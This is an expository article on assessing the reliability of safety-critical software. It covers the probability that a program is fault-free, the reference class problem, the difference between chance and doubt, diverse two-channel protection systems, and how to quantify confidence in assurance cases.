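Littlewood and Rushby propose the same approach for software, treating the program as a random selection from the set of all programs. The problem and the way the developers work and check their results determine how likely each program is to be selected. If every program scores 0 when it is fault-free for this problem and 1 otherwise, the average score over many selections is 1 − Pp. Rushby describes the population more loosely as all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same design problem, and later adds that this software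 should have had the same degree of assurance.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, picture this with two urns. One contains all the demands a system can face, and operating the system means drawing from it repeatedly. The other contains all the programs a development process could have produced for the problem, and the developers draw from it once, by writing the software. The programs belong in one urn only if the teams that could have written them have comparable competence and experience and use the same engineering practices. Zhao and colleagues concede that readers may be less comfortable with the urn of programs than with the urn of demands.

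A small invented population makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a process could yield 200 equally likely programs, of which 190 are fault-free, nine have a pfd of 10^-4 and one has a pfd of 9.1 × 10^-3. The ten faulty programs have a mean pfd of 10^-3. Someone who draws a program at random and runs it on one random demand will see a failure with probability

10/200 × 10^-3 = 5 × 10^-5.

The pfd of 5 × 10^-5 is an average over the population, and no program in it has that pfd. It would therefore be wrong to treat the figure as the pfd of the program the developers delivered. The error becomes large over many demands. A program with a pfd of 5 × 10^-5 would have a 61% chance of surviving 10,000 demands, but a program drawn from this population has a 97% chance, because nearly all the failures would come from a few bad programs.

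Zhao and colleagues treat the 27 student programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment as an informal population, a small real version of the urn. Six of the programs never failed in testing, which suggests a Pp of 6/27, or about 0.22, for students working on that problem. The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few programs. At 95% confidence, the data are compatible with a share of such programs as low as about 10%. The recent replication with AI coding agents shows that it has become easier to produce many programs for the same problem, though a share calculated from them would describe the agents' work, not a human team's.

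### One program and many populations

The population gives Pp a meaning as a frequency, but that frequency describes the development process rather than any one program. A regulator who approved all 200 programs would let through ten faulty ones, so the 5% is directly relevant to a policy of approving software from this process. Passengers on one aircraft type, however, depend on a single program, which the developers have already written.

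One reply is to treat the probability of imperfection as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. Littlewood and Rushby also describe it this way, as an assessor's degree of belief that there is at least one demand on which the program fails. The total-probability derivation still holds, since it uses only the ordinary rules of probability, but its result is now a degree of belief too. An assessor who puts 5% on the program being faulty, and expects a pfd of 10^-3 if it is, should believe to degree 5 × 10^-5 that it will fail on the next demand. The program's own pfd remains an unknown number that may well be zero. A degree of belief seems adequate for a rule that a failure must be "not anticipated", which already refers to what people have reason to expect. It is less satisfactory for a limit on the failure rate of this particular system, because the average can be low even when there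 is a small chance that the system is far over the limit.

The assessor also has to decide which population the program belongs to. Suppose experienced teams would write 150 of the 200 programs, three of them faulty, and new teams would write the other 50, seven of them faulty. A program from a new team then has a 5% chance of being faulty if the assessor counts all 200 programs, and a 14% chance if the assessor counts only the 50 from new teams. The assessor could divide the 50 further by programming language, by whether anyone proved the code correct, and so on. Each division can change the share, until only the program under assessment is left and the share is either zero or one.

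This is the reference class problem. People usually regard it as a difficulty, often a fatal one, for those who define probabilities as frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main interpretations, including the subjective one, have their own variants of it. A software assessor who bases a degree of belief on past projects still has to choose which projects to look at, and two reasonable assessors may choose differently.

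A common rule of thumb is to use the narrowest class that still has enough members for a reliable estimate. In the example, that probably means the new teams. But if the 50 programs were only a sample of what new teams produce, the true share of faulty ones could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%, so the more relevant class gives a less precise estimate. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what assessors of reactors and airliners mostly face.

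A further difficulty for safety software looks more serious than the philosophical one. By definition, the population consists of programs for the same problem, but no company builds the same protection system 200 times. The existing records cover different programs for different problems, and Rushby expects the probability of perfection to be lower for harder problems. Anyone who uses those records therefore has to argue that the old problems were about as hard as the new one. Bertolino and Strigini accept that in most cases the past programs are too few, and their similarity too doubtful, to support a high Pp. They complain that where a high Pp is plausible, nobody is collecting the statistics that would show it.

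### Past products that only look fault-free

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways a company with good records of comparable products can use them to argue for a Pp for the next one. It can point to a series of earlier products, from the same process, that proved to be fault-free. Or it can combine the number of faults expected before verification with the fraction that verification catches. For example, if such programs start with five faults on average and verification catches 99% of them, an average of 0.05 faults remain per program. At most one program in 20 can then be faulty, so Pp is at least 0.95.

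Both arguments depend on how many faults the earlier products had, which nobody can know for certain. A product may pass every check, run for 20 years without trouble, and still contain a fault that no demand has triggered. The 99% has the same weakness, because the calculation omits any fault that everyone missed.

Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem with "quasi-fault-freeness". A long record without failures cannot show that a product's pfd is zero, but it can make it very likely that the pfd is either zero or close to it, and the difference may not matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues define a program as quasi-perfect if its pfd is below a small threshold ε, which the assessor chooses so that such a program would probably never fail in its service life. In their nuclear example, a protection system receives about two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure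 in those 100 demands, ε should be about 10^-4.

The earlier derivations need only small changes. Let Pq be the probability that the program is quasi-fault-free. Then

P(fails) ≤ ε × Pq + P(fails | not quasi-fault-free) × (1 − Pq), and R(t) ≥ Pq × (1 − ε)^t.

With ε = 10^-4 and Pq = 0.9, the reactor system has at least an 89% chance of surviving its 100 demands, compared with 90% if 0.9 were the probability that it was truly fault-free. However, the new bound declines with use and falls to 33% after 10,000 demands, so a system with a longer life needs a smaller ε. For the airliner with 3.6 million flights, ε would have to be about 3 × 10^-9 per flight.

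For an individual product, this brings back the tiny failure probabilities that testing could not establish, but the assessor can look at whole lifetimes instead. Suppose 29 earlier products from the same process each completed a service life like the planned one without a safety failure. If fewer than 90% of such products could do this, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be less than 5%, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Without knowing whether any of the 29 was fault-free, the assessor can therefore use the zero-failure rule to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of products from this process last a lifetime without a safety failure.

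Few organisations have 29 comparable products with complete service histories, and deciding which products are comparable raises the reference class problem again. Strigini and Povyakalo think that, for the time being, their approach suits organisations that keep good internal data. They only outline how to reason from past products to a new one, and suggest a single statistical model of the whole product family as the next step.

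Unlike fault-freeness, quasi-fault-freeness also depends on the operational profile. Demands that trigger a fault once in a million years at one plant may arise every month at another, so an assessor has to state the conditions of use along with the claim.

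## Separating chance in the world from doubt about the system

An assessor can multiply the probability that a program is faulty by the pfd it would have if faulty, but two very different systems can have the same product. Suppose system X is known to have a pfd of exactly 10^-5. System Y is probably fault-free, but has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes its pfd 10^-3. Y's average pfd is 0.01 × 10^-3 = 10^-5, so the two systems are equally likely to fail on the next demand.

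Over 10,000 demands, X survives with probability (1 − 10^-5)^10,000, or about 0.905, so it has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once. Y has a 1% chance, because it almost certainly fails at some point if it is faulty and never fails otherwise. The expected number of failures is 0.1 for both, but X would most likely fail once if it failed at all, whereas a faulty Y would fail about ten times.

The two systems also respond differently to evidence. If X handles 1,000 demands without failing, its pfd is still 10^-5. A faulty Y would get through 1,000 demands with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, while a fault-free Y would be certain to. After such a run, Bayes' rule puts the chance that Y is faulty at

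(0.01 × 0.368) / (0.01 × 0.368 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0037,

which lowers its average pfd to about 3.7 × 10^-6. A single failure would instead prove that Y is faulty and raise the average to 10^-3.

Which system is safer depends on the requirement. A regulator who wants no failures in 10,000 demands should prefer Y. If the rule is that the pfd must not exceed 10^-4, X certainly complies, while Y has a 1% chance of having a pfd ten times the limit.

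### A doubt that every copy shares

Suppose 100 plants install the same program and each meets 100 demands. With X, the chance that five or more plants have a failure is less than one in ten million. With Y, it is nearly 1%, because if one copy has the fault, they all do. If each plant instead used a different program, with an independent 1% chance of having such a fault, five or more plants would have failures about as rarely as with X.

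Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers who assess structures that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other. When Y's true pfd is unknown, a failure at one plant raises the expected pfd at all 100 plants a hundredfold, although it would not change the estimate of someone who knew the true pfd. The owner of a large fleet therefore can't count on uncertainty about Y's pfd to average out across plants the way wear in individual valves does.

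Identical copies inside one plant are more likely to fail together, since they receive the same demands. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that an unusual event or plant condition can trigger a hidden design defect in all the redundant parts of a digital safety system and make them all fail. A second copy of X would not help, because it would fail on the same demands as the first.

### Calculating in two stages

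For a single event, the distinction may not matter. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes this point about one toss of a coin that may be biased, where chance and doubt combine into a single uncertainty about the result. For anything that involves several demands or several copies, an assessor can keep the two apart by calculating in two stages:

1. Treat the unknown parameters as known, and work out the probability of the outcome.
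2. Average that probability over the assessor's beliefs about the parameters.

If the unknown parameter is the pfd, p, and the outcome is surviving n demands, the first stage gives (1 − p)^n. The second stage averages this over beliefs about p, giving E[(1 − p)^n]. For Y with n = 10,000, this is about 0.99. Averaging p first gives (1 − 10^-5)^10,000, or 0.905, which is the answer for X.

That mistake is conservative when estimating survival. As p rises, (1 − p)^n falls steeply at first and then more gently, so averaging first can only make survival look less likely than it is. For repeated failures, however, the mistake is dangerously optimistic. The chance of failing on both of two given demands is E[p²], which is 10^-10 for X but 0.01 × (10^-3)² = 10^-8 for Y. An assessor who squared Y's average pfd would underestimate this chance by a factor of 100.

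Structural engineers use the same two layers. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 2.7 × 10^-3. But engineers estimate those averages from limited data. Suppose the average strength is equally likely to be 45 or 55. The failure probability is then either 1.0 × 10^-2 or 5.8 × 10^-4. The mean of these is 5.4 × 10^-3, twice the figure from the best estimate of 50.

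Assessors who don't want to assign a probability to each value can report the whole range of failure probabilities instead. Li and colleagues discuss several such methods and complain that many authors still mix the two kinds of uncertainty, even though the theory is well understood.

Separating them can mislead readers too. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that people may misinterpret the resulting confidence bounds. In the extreme case of Y, an assessor can be 99% confident that its pfd is zero even though its average pfd is 10^-5. Someone who saw only the confidence bound would conclude there was no risk.

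### Two legs of an argument

An assurance case can keep chance and doubt apart in its structure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way of building such cases and illustrate it with a system whose pfd comes from random tests. Their imaginary analyst starts with a report that the system passed N tests and a claim that its pfd is no worse than x. The report is weak evidence, because almost any program will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore changes the evidence to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures observed. A statistical model such as the zero-failure rule then supports the claim about x with a stated confidence. This reasoning is the left leg of the argument.

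The right leg deals with reasons to distrust the left one. The testers may have used an unsound oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct. They may have carried out the procedure badly, or tested a different build from the one that will go into service. The analyst has to answer each of these doubts and then support the claim that the list is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby say the left leg deals with aleatory uncertainty and the right leg with epistemic uncertainty. These labels are a little loose, because being 99% confident in a pfd after 4,603 clean demands also involves doubt about a parameter, yet it appears on the left. A clearer difference is that more testing reduces the doubt on the left but not the doubt on the right. For example, an oracle that accepts a certain wrong output in the first test will still accept it in the ten-thousandth.

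*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some doubts remain however much data people collect from the conditions of use, but that a single observation of another kind removes them. Whether a doubt is reducible therefore depends on which kinds of evidence people can gather. For the oracle, one comparison with an independently calculated answer might be enough.

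The separation into legs fails when the doubts interact. A strange test result, for example, may cast doubt on both the program and the oracle. In such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby combine everything in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. They concede that experts can seldom supply all the distributions such a model needs.

They also recommend developing general theories, such as a theory of sound testing, separately from any particular case, so that reviewers can check them once and reuse them. The link between fault-freeness and reliability is now one of these theories, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

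### Where the line falls depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. On this view, an uncertainty can change category when someone builds a better model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which stops being pure chance once the model includes the coin's physical state. Likewise, the next demand on a reactor's protection system is a matter of chance to someone who has only an operational profile, but an engineer who has studied the plant's ageing pumps might partly predict it.

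The chance that a program is faulty can also be classed as either chance in the world or doubt about the system. Littlewood and Rushby treat the program as a draw from a population, so they count its probability of imperfection as aleatory and only the value of that probability as a matter of doubt. Statisticians who follow Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probability is degree of belief, would count both as doubt.

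The calculation seems to depend only on which unknowns change from one demand to the next and which stay fixed. Y's developers either left the fault in or they didn't, and every copy runs the same program on every later demand. Modellers who agree on this will calculate the same 1% chance of failure in 10,000 demands, whatever they call the uncertainty. A modeller who treats the fault's presence as a new random draw on each demand is modelling X instead of Y.

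Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate takes work. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method for assessing earthquake hazards that requires this separation. The reviewers expected handling uncertainty to take much or even most of the effort in an analysis.

### Two channels, one of them possibly fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby apply the two stages to a problem that one of them had encountered at Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, a software-based primary and a simpler hard-wired secondary. Either can shut the reactor down, an arrangement engineers call "one out of two". The primary system's software is complex partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages the system's spare components.

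Assessors would like to multiply the failure probabilities of the two channels, but versions of a program tend to fail together on hard demands. If A and B are the two channels, the chance that both fail is

pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs were hard and each version failed on a tenth of them, the product is 10^-6 and the covariance is 9.9 × 10^-5. The covariance therefore accounts for nearly all of the risk, and assessors rarely have a way to estimate it.

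Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. For the complex channel A they use a pfd, pA. For B they use the probability that it is not fault-free, pB, which is one minus its Pp. The first stage treats both numbers as known and leaves out hardware failures:

1. On a given demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either faulty or fault-free. Of the four combinations, the system can fail only when A fails and B is faulty. So P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails and B is faulty) × P(A fails and B is faulty).
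2. Nobody knows how often a faulty B would also fail on the demands that defeat A. The cautious assumption is that it always would, which makes the first factor 1. So P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is faulty).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A fails and B is faulty) = P(A fails | B is faulty) × pB.
4. Whether B is faulty does not depend on which demand arrives. Once pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so P(A fails | B is faulty) = pA.

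Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If A has a pfd of 10^-3 and there is a 1% chance that B is faulty, the system's probability of failure is at most 10^-5. The fourth step would be wrong if the claim about B were also a pfd, because B's failure on a demand would suggest that the demand was hard, and A would then be more likely to fail too.

As with the bound for a single program, the claim about B must be that it is fault-free, not merely that it has been proved correct. The method's main drawback is the assumption in the second step. If a faulty B would handle 99 of every 100 demands that A gets wrong, the bound is a hundred times too high.

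### When beliefs about the channels go together

The second stage averages pA × pB over the assessor's beliefs. For any two uncertain quantities,

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB).

The covariance appears again, but it now measures how strongly the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are correlated. If those beliefs are independent, the covariance is zero and the assessor can multiply the two averages. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short account of the method for engineers, answers "likely no" to whether the beliefs should be independent, because the developers of both channels may have misread the same requirement.

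Suppose an assessor puts 1% on such a misreading. If it happened, A fails on one demand in ten and B is certainly faulty, so pA = 0.1 and pB = 1. Otherwise pA = 10^-4 and pB = 10^-3. The averages are

E[pA] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 10^-4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-3, and

E[pB] = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-2.

Multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10^-5. But the average of the product is

E[pA × pB] = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.99 × 10^-4 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-3,

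which is more than 80 times higher. Almost all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that both channels are bad at once. The simple product misses this because it treats trouble in A as no reason to expect trouble in B.

### Claim limits and the shared doubt

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving the shared doubt a term of its own. Let C be the assessor's probability that some fault affects both channels. They assume that in this case A fails on every demand and B is certainly faulty, so the system always fails. If beliefs about the two channels are independent once that possibility is set aside, then

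P(system fails) ≤ C × 1 + (1 − C) × PA* × PB*,

where PA* and PB* are the average beliefs about pA and pB given that there is no shared fault. Since 1 − C is less than one, and the ordinary averages PA and PB are at least as high as the starred ones, a simpler bound also holds:

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB.

Littlewood and Rushby think that 10^-7 could be plausible for shared faults alone, since the channels have little in common except the top-level safety requirements, but they suggest using 10^-5 so that C also covers any other dependence between the assessor's beliefs. They take this idea from claim limits, which are the lowest probabilities assessors will accept, whatever the argument. In 2012 they reported that British assessors commonly set the limit for a whole system at around 10^-4 or 10^-5, and that the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems was 10^-5.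 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has since put a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation.

With C = 10^-5, PA* = 10^-3 and PB* = 10^-2, the result is about 2 × 10^-5. The account for engineers uses 10^-3 for PB* and gets 1.1 × 10^-5. It states the nuclear limit per operating hour, which is not interchangeable with a limit per demand. A failure rate of 10^-5 per hour means about an 8% chance of failure in a year.

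At these values, C soon becomes the dominant term. Improving both channels to 10^-4 lowers their product from 10^-5 to 10^-8 but only halves the total. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that people may need to distrust claims of extreme reliability that depend on shared faults being very rare, or that the method may be too crude for such systems because C combines real shared faults with mere dependence between beliefs.

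An assessor must still state a doubt that is larger than the claim limit. If they give a shared misreading a 1% probability, they have to set C to 0.01, which makes the bound about 0.01. This is ten times the exact answer of 10^-3, because the formula assumes that A always fails after a misreading, whereas in the example it fails one time in ten.

Littlewood and Rushby also argue that shared faults are the only sound reason for beliefs about the two channels to be dependent. This seems too strong. Suppose one company builds both channels, and an assessor thinks it equally likely that the company is careful (pA = 10^-4, pB = 10^-3) or careless (pA = 10^-3, pB = 0.1). Even if no single fault affects both channels, evidence against one still counts against the other. The average pA times the average pB is 2.8 × 10^-5, but the average of pA × pB is 5.0 × 10^-5. Adding a C of 10^-5 to the first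 figure gives only 3.8 × 10^-5, so the bound is too low. A C of 10^-4 would have covered the difference.

An aircraft in flight can't switch to a safe state as a reactor can, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the method to a complex operational program with a simple monitor that raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is then at most M + FA × PB, where FA is the failure rate of the operational program, PB is the probability that the monitor is faulty, and M is the failure rate due to anything the two share, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make M very small, which would avoid the lower limit that C imposes.

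The monitor can also raise false alarms. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a high probability that it was free of faults would not have prevented the reset.

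### Bounds that do not need independence

An assessor who can't rule out dependence can still get a bound by assuming the worst about it. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, ask the assessor only for separate statements about each channel, such as "I am 95% sure that channel A's pfd is below 10^-5". Here the claim is 10^-5 and the doubt is 5%.

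Let the claims be pA and pB, and the doubts αA and αB, with αA the smaller. Suppose the assessor is also certain that the true values do not exceed some upper limits uA and uB. The average is highest when the doubts coincide, so that whenever A is worse than claimed, B is too. One of their theorems can then be written as

E[system pfd] ≤ pA × pB × (1 − αB) + pA × uB × (αB − αA) + uA × uB × αA.

The three terms cover the cases where both claims hold, where only B's claim fails, and where both fail. In the misreading example, both doubts are 0.01 and the upper limits are 0.1 and 1, so the bound is 10^-3. This equals the exact average, so the shared misreading is the worst dependence consistent with those separate beliefs.

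The bound depends heavily on what else the assessor can state. In the table, the assessor is 95% sure that A's pfd is below 10^-5 and 95% sure that B's probability of being faulty is below 10^-2.

| What the assessor can add | Bound on the system's average pfd |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| A's pfd is certainly below 10^-3, and B's probability of being faulty certainly below 0.1 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| The average beliefs are no higher than 10^-5 and 10^-2 | 2 × 10^-6 |
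| The same averages, and independent beliefs | 10^-7 |

Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10^-5 for the second case, but one term in their calculation is a hundred times too large. Without upper limits, the result is close to useless, because the 5% doubt then includes the possibility that the system always fails.

Some assessors reported that they guard against dependence by multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures. This is safe if each figure is at least one standard deviation above the assessor's average belief. In the misreading example, the standard deviations are about nine times the averages, and multiplying figures one standard deviation above the averages gives 1.2 × 10^-3, just above the exact answer. Dependence matters much less when beliefs are less spread out. In one example, the average beliefs are 4.8 × 10^-4 for A and 4.7 × 10^-3 for B, with a smooth distribution around each.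 Assuming independence gives 2.3 × 10^-6, and dependence could not raise this above 3.8 × 10^-6.

They also derive a bound on confidence, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The product of the true values can exceed pA × pB only if at least one value exceeds its claim, and the probability of that is at most αA + αB. The assessor in the table can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-7, without assuming anything about dependence.

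In the misreading example, the same rule gives at least 98% confidence that the pfd is 10^-7 or better, although the average pfd is 10^-3. The assessor needs the average to judge the risk on the next demand. The confidence bound is far more informative for a lifetime of 10,000 demands, because it implies that the chance of no failure is at least 0.98 × (1 − 10^-7)^10,000, or about 98%. Treating the average as the system's known pfd would put the chance of no failure below one in 20,000.

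## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

The calculations so far have started from statements such as "there is a 1% chance that channel B is faulty". An assessor can defend a figure like that only by deriving it from an assurance case, which is written mostly in ordinary English. Researchers have published many ways to do this but haven't agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, doubt that any single measurement can capture confidence in a case. In their approach, an assessor decides whether the argument is sound before attaching a probability to it.

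### What makes an argument sound

Assurance 2.0 treats the argument as an informal proof. The subclaims in each step must together guarantee the claim above them, not merely make it likely. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) gives the example of an airplane, which is not safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A timing argument can meet the standard. If three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system responds within 10 milliseconds, provided that the links between them add no more than one. Assurance 2.0 calls such a proviso a side-claim, and it needs support like any other claim. When developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

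An argument is valid if all its steps work in this way, and sound if its premises are also true. Nobody can be certain of the premises, so assessors accept a premise when the evidence for it passes some threshold. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the case might be wrong. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to record every defeater in the case. Until someone investigates a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does everything that rests on that claim. If the defeater is correct, the developers have to change the argument or the system. If it isn't, later reviewers who raise the same question can see from the record that someone has already answered it.

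The search can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Rushby takes this standard from epistemology, the study of knowledge, and illustrates it with a story from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees that a clock reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would lose that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. Developers who tested the wrong build might likewise be right that their program is safe, but only by luck.

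Rushby accepts that nobody can think of everything, but argues that the standard requires developers to say why they believe their list of hazards or assumptions is complete, and to give evidence that reviewers can challenge. This makes the doubt visible but doesn't remove it. Assurance 2.0 also allows small doubts to remain if their total risk is negligible. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not. A verdict of "sound" therefore leaves out some doubt, and it is the same whether the developers tested thoroughly or only just enough.

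### Probable claims and justified ones

Accepting every claim that is probable enough can lead to contradiction, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so someone who accepts every claim that is more than 99% probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If they also accept whatever follows from those claims taken together, they must conclude that no ticket will win, which they know is false. Kyburg avoided this by denying that someone who accepts each of several claims must also accept that they are all true.

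David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also believes that the book contains some mistakes, because long books nearly always do, and apologises for them in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

Assessors of a large assurance case are in a similar position to this author. Suppose a case rests on 500 premises, and the assessors are 99.9% sure of each. They would probably accept every one, and if the reasoning is valid, they would have to accept the top claim. But if the premises are independent, the chance that all 500 are true is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

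The lottery also shows that a claim can be very probable without much justification. Before the draw, a ticket holder can be 99.9% sure that their ticket will lose, but many philosophers would deny that they know it, since they have learned nothing that sets their ticket apart from the winner. Similarly, if 990 of a company's last 1,000 comparable programs were fault-free, an assessor could be about 99% sure that the next one is too without reading its assurance case, and could use that figure as the probability that it is fault-free. But the assessor would have no reason specific to that program for approving it.

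### A probability in the claim or attached to it

A number in an assurance case can be part of a claim or express confidence in one. The claim "the pfd is at most 10^-4" puts an upper bound on how often the system fails, and the developers have to support that bound inside the argument, for example with a long enough run of failure-free demands. In "I am 95% confident that the system is correct", the claim is "the system is correct", and the 95% describes the assessor's belief in it.

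Bloomfield and Rushby call these internal and external assessments. They recommend internal assessment when a regulator has set a numerical target, as happens with some nuclear systems. The two can also be combined. For example, an argument might include the chance that sensors fail during a mission, while the assessor's remaining doubt about the argument is assessed separately.

An assessor who is 95% confident that a system is correct, in a sense that rules out every safety failure, can take 0.95 as the probability that the system is fault-free. The same confidence that the pfd is at most 10^-4 does not give this probability, because a system with a pfd of 5 × 10^-5 satisfies the claim and still has a fault.

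### How well the evidence discriminates

An external assessment starts with the evidence. Assurance 2.0 separates what developers measured, such as the coverage their tests achieved, from what they want to conclude, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. The assessor's confidence in that conclusion, C, is its probability given the evidence, E, written P(C | E). But this can be high simply because the assessor was confident all along. To find out how much the evidence contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure from the statistician I. J. Good, which came out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

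Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false. Evidence that is equally likely either way scores zero. The measure also equals the change that the evidence makes to the logarithm of the odds on C, where the odds are the probability that C is true divided by the probability that it is false.

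Suppose an assessor is already 95% sure that a program is correct, or odds of 19 to 1. A correct program would pass a set of tests 98% of the time, and an incorrect one 49% of the time. A pass doubles the odds to 38 to 1 and raises confidence to 97.4%. Nearly all of that confidence was there before the tests, and Good's measure of the evidence they add is only 0.30 (with logarithms to base 10). If an incorrect program would pass just 2% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 49, giving a measure of 1.69 and confidence of 99.9%.

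This is also a reason to collect different kinds of evidence. After thousands of passed tests, another pass is likely whether or not the program is correct, so it is only weak evidence of correctness. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, could still give an unexpected result.

Assessors have to apply Good's measure to the exact claim that matters, because evidence that supports a claim does not always support its consequences. Learning that a hidden card is an ace multiplies the odds that it is the ace of hearts by 17. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red, yet the probability that it is red is still one half. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for every part of a compound claim.

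They admit that such probabilities are hard to estimate, and allow assessors to use rough categories such as "confident" (0.9) or "surprised" (0.1). Even a rough estimate of P(E | not C) seems worthwhile, because to make it people have to imagine that the system is faulty and ask whether the evidence would look any different.

### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

After assigning a confidence to each piece of evidence, the assessor has to calculate the confidence in the claims that rest on it. Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby did this in one of two ways. A step in a sound argument requires all its subclaims to be true, so if the subclaims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences in them. A more cautious assessor can add up the doubts instead, which requires no assumption about dependence, as in the confidence bound for two channels.

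| Subclaims, each at 0.99 | Product of confidences | One minus the sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 |

Real cases can have hundreds of pieces of evidence, so these rules nearly always give low confidence in the top claim. They also ignore the shape of the argument, because only the numbers at the bottom affect the result. Worse, deleting evidence raises the result. If developers are 95% confident from testing that their program has no unreachable code, and then add static analysis that gives 90% confidence in the same claim, the product falls from 0.95 to 0.855.

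This is because both rules treat every subclaim as one more thing that could be wrong, but some subclaims support others. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. The sum of doubts is still a correct bound on the chance that several claims are all true, but it is the wrong calculation when the top claim could be true without all of them.

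### Rules that depend on what the subclaims are for

The new method is based on how much of the doubt about the parent claim each subclaim removes. Bloomfield and Rushby picture the ways the parent claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim covers part of it. The calculation depends on how the covered parts overlap. In the table, c1, c2 and c3 are confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims, and d1, d2 and d3 are the matching doubts.

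| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent support for the same claim | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | 0.997 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | At least the largest of c1, c2 and c3 | 0.90 |
| Partitioned: each covers separate cases, with weights w | w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + w3 × c3 | 0.865 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before | c1 × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
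| Older rule: product | c1 × c2 × c3 | 0.612 |
| Older rule: sum of doubts | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3) | 0.55 |

The partitioned result uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cumulative result uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95. The same three confidences give doubts from 0.3% to 45%, so the choice of rule can matter far more than the precision of the inputs.

The unreachable-code example shows how an assessor would use the rule for diverse subclaims:

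1. Testing leaves a doubt of 0.05, and static analysis leaves a doubt of 0.10.
2. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence is 99.5%.
3. The step has a side-claim that the two methods really are diverse and together sufficient. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, confidence in the parent claim is 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.6%.

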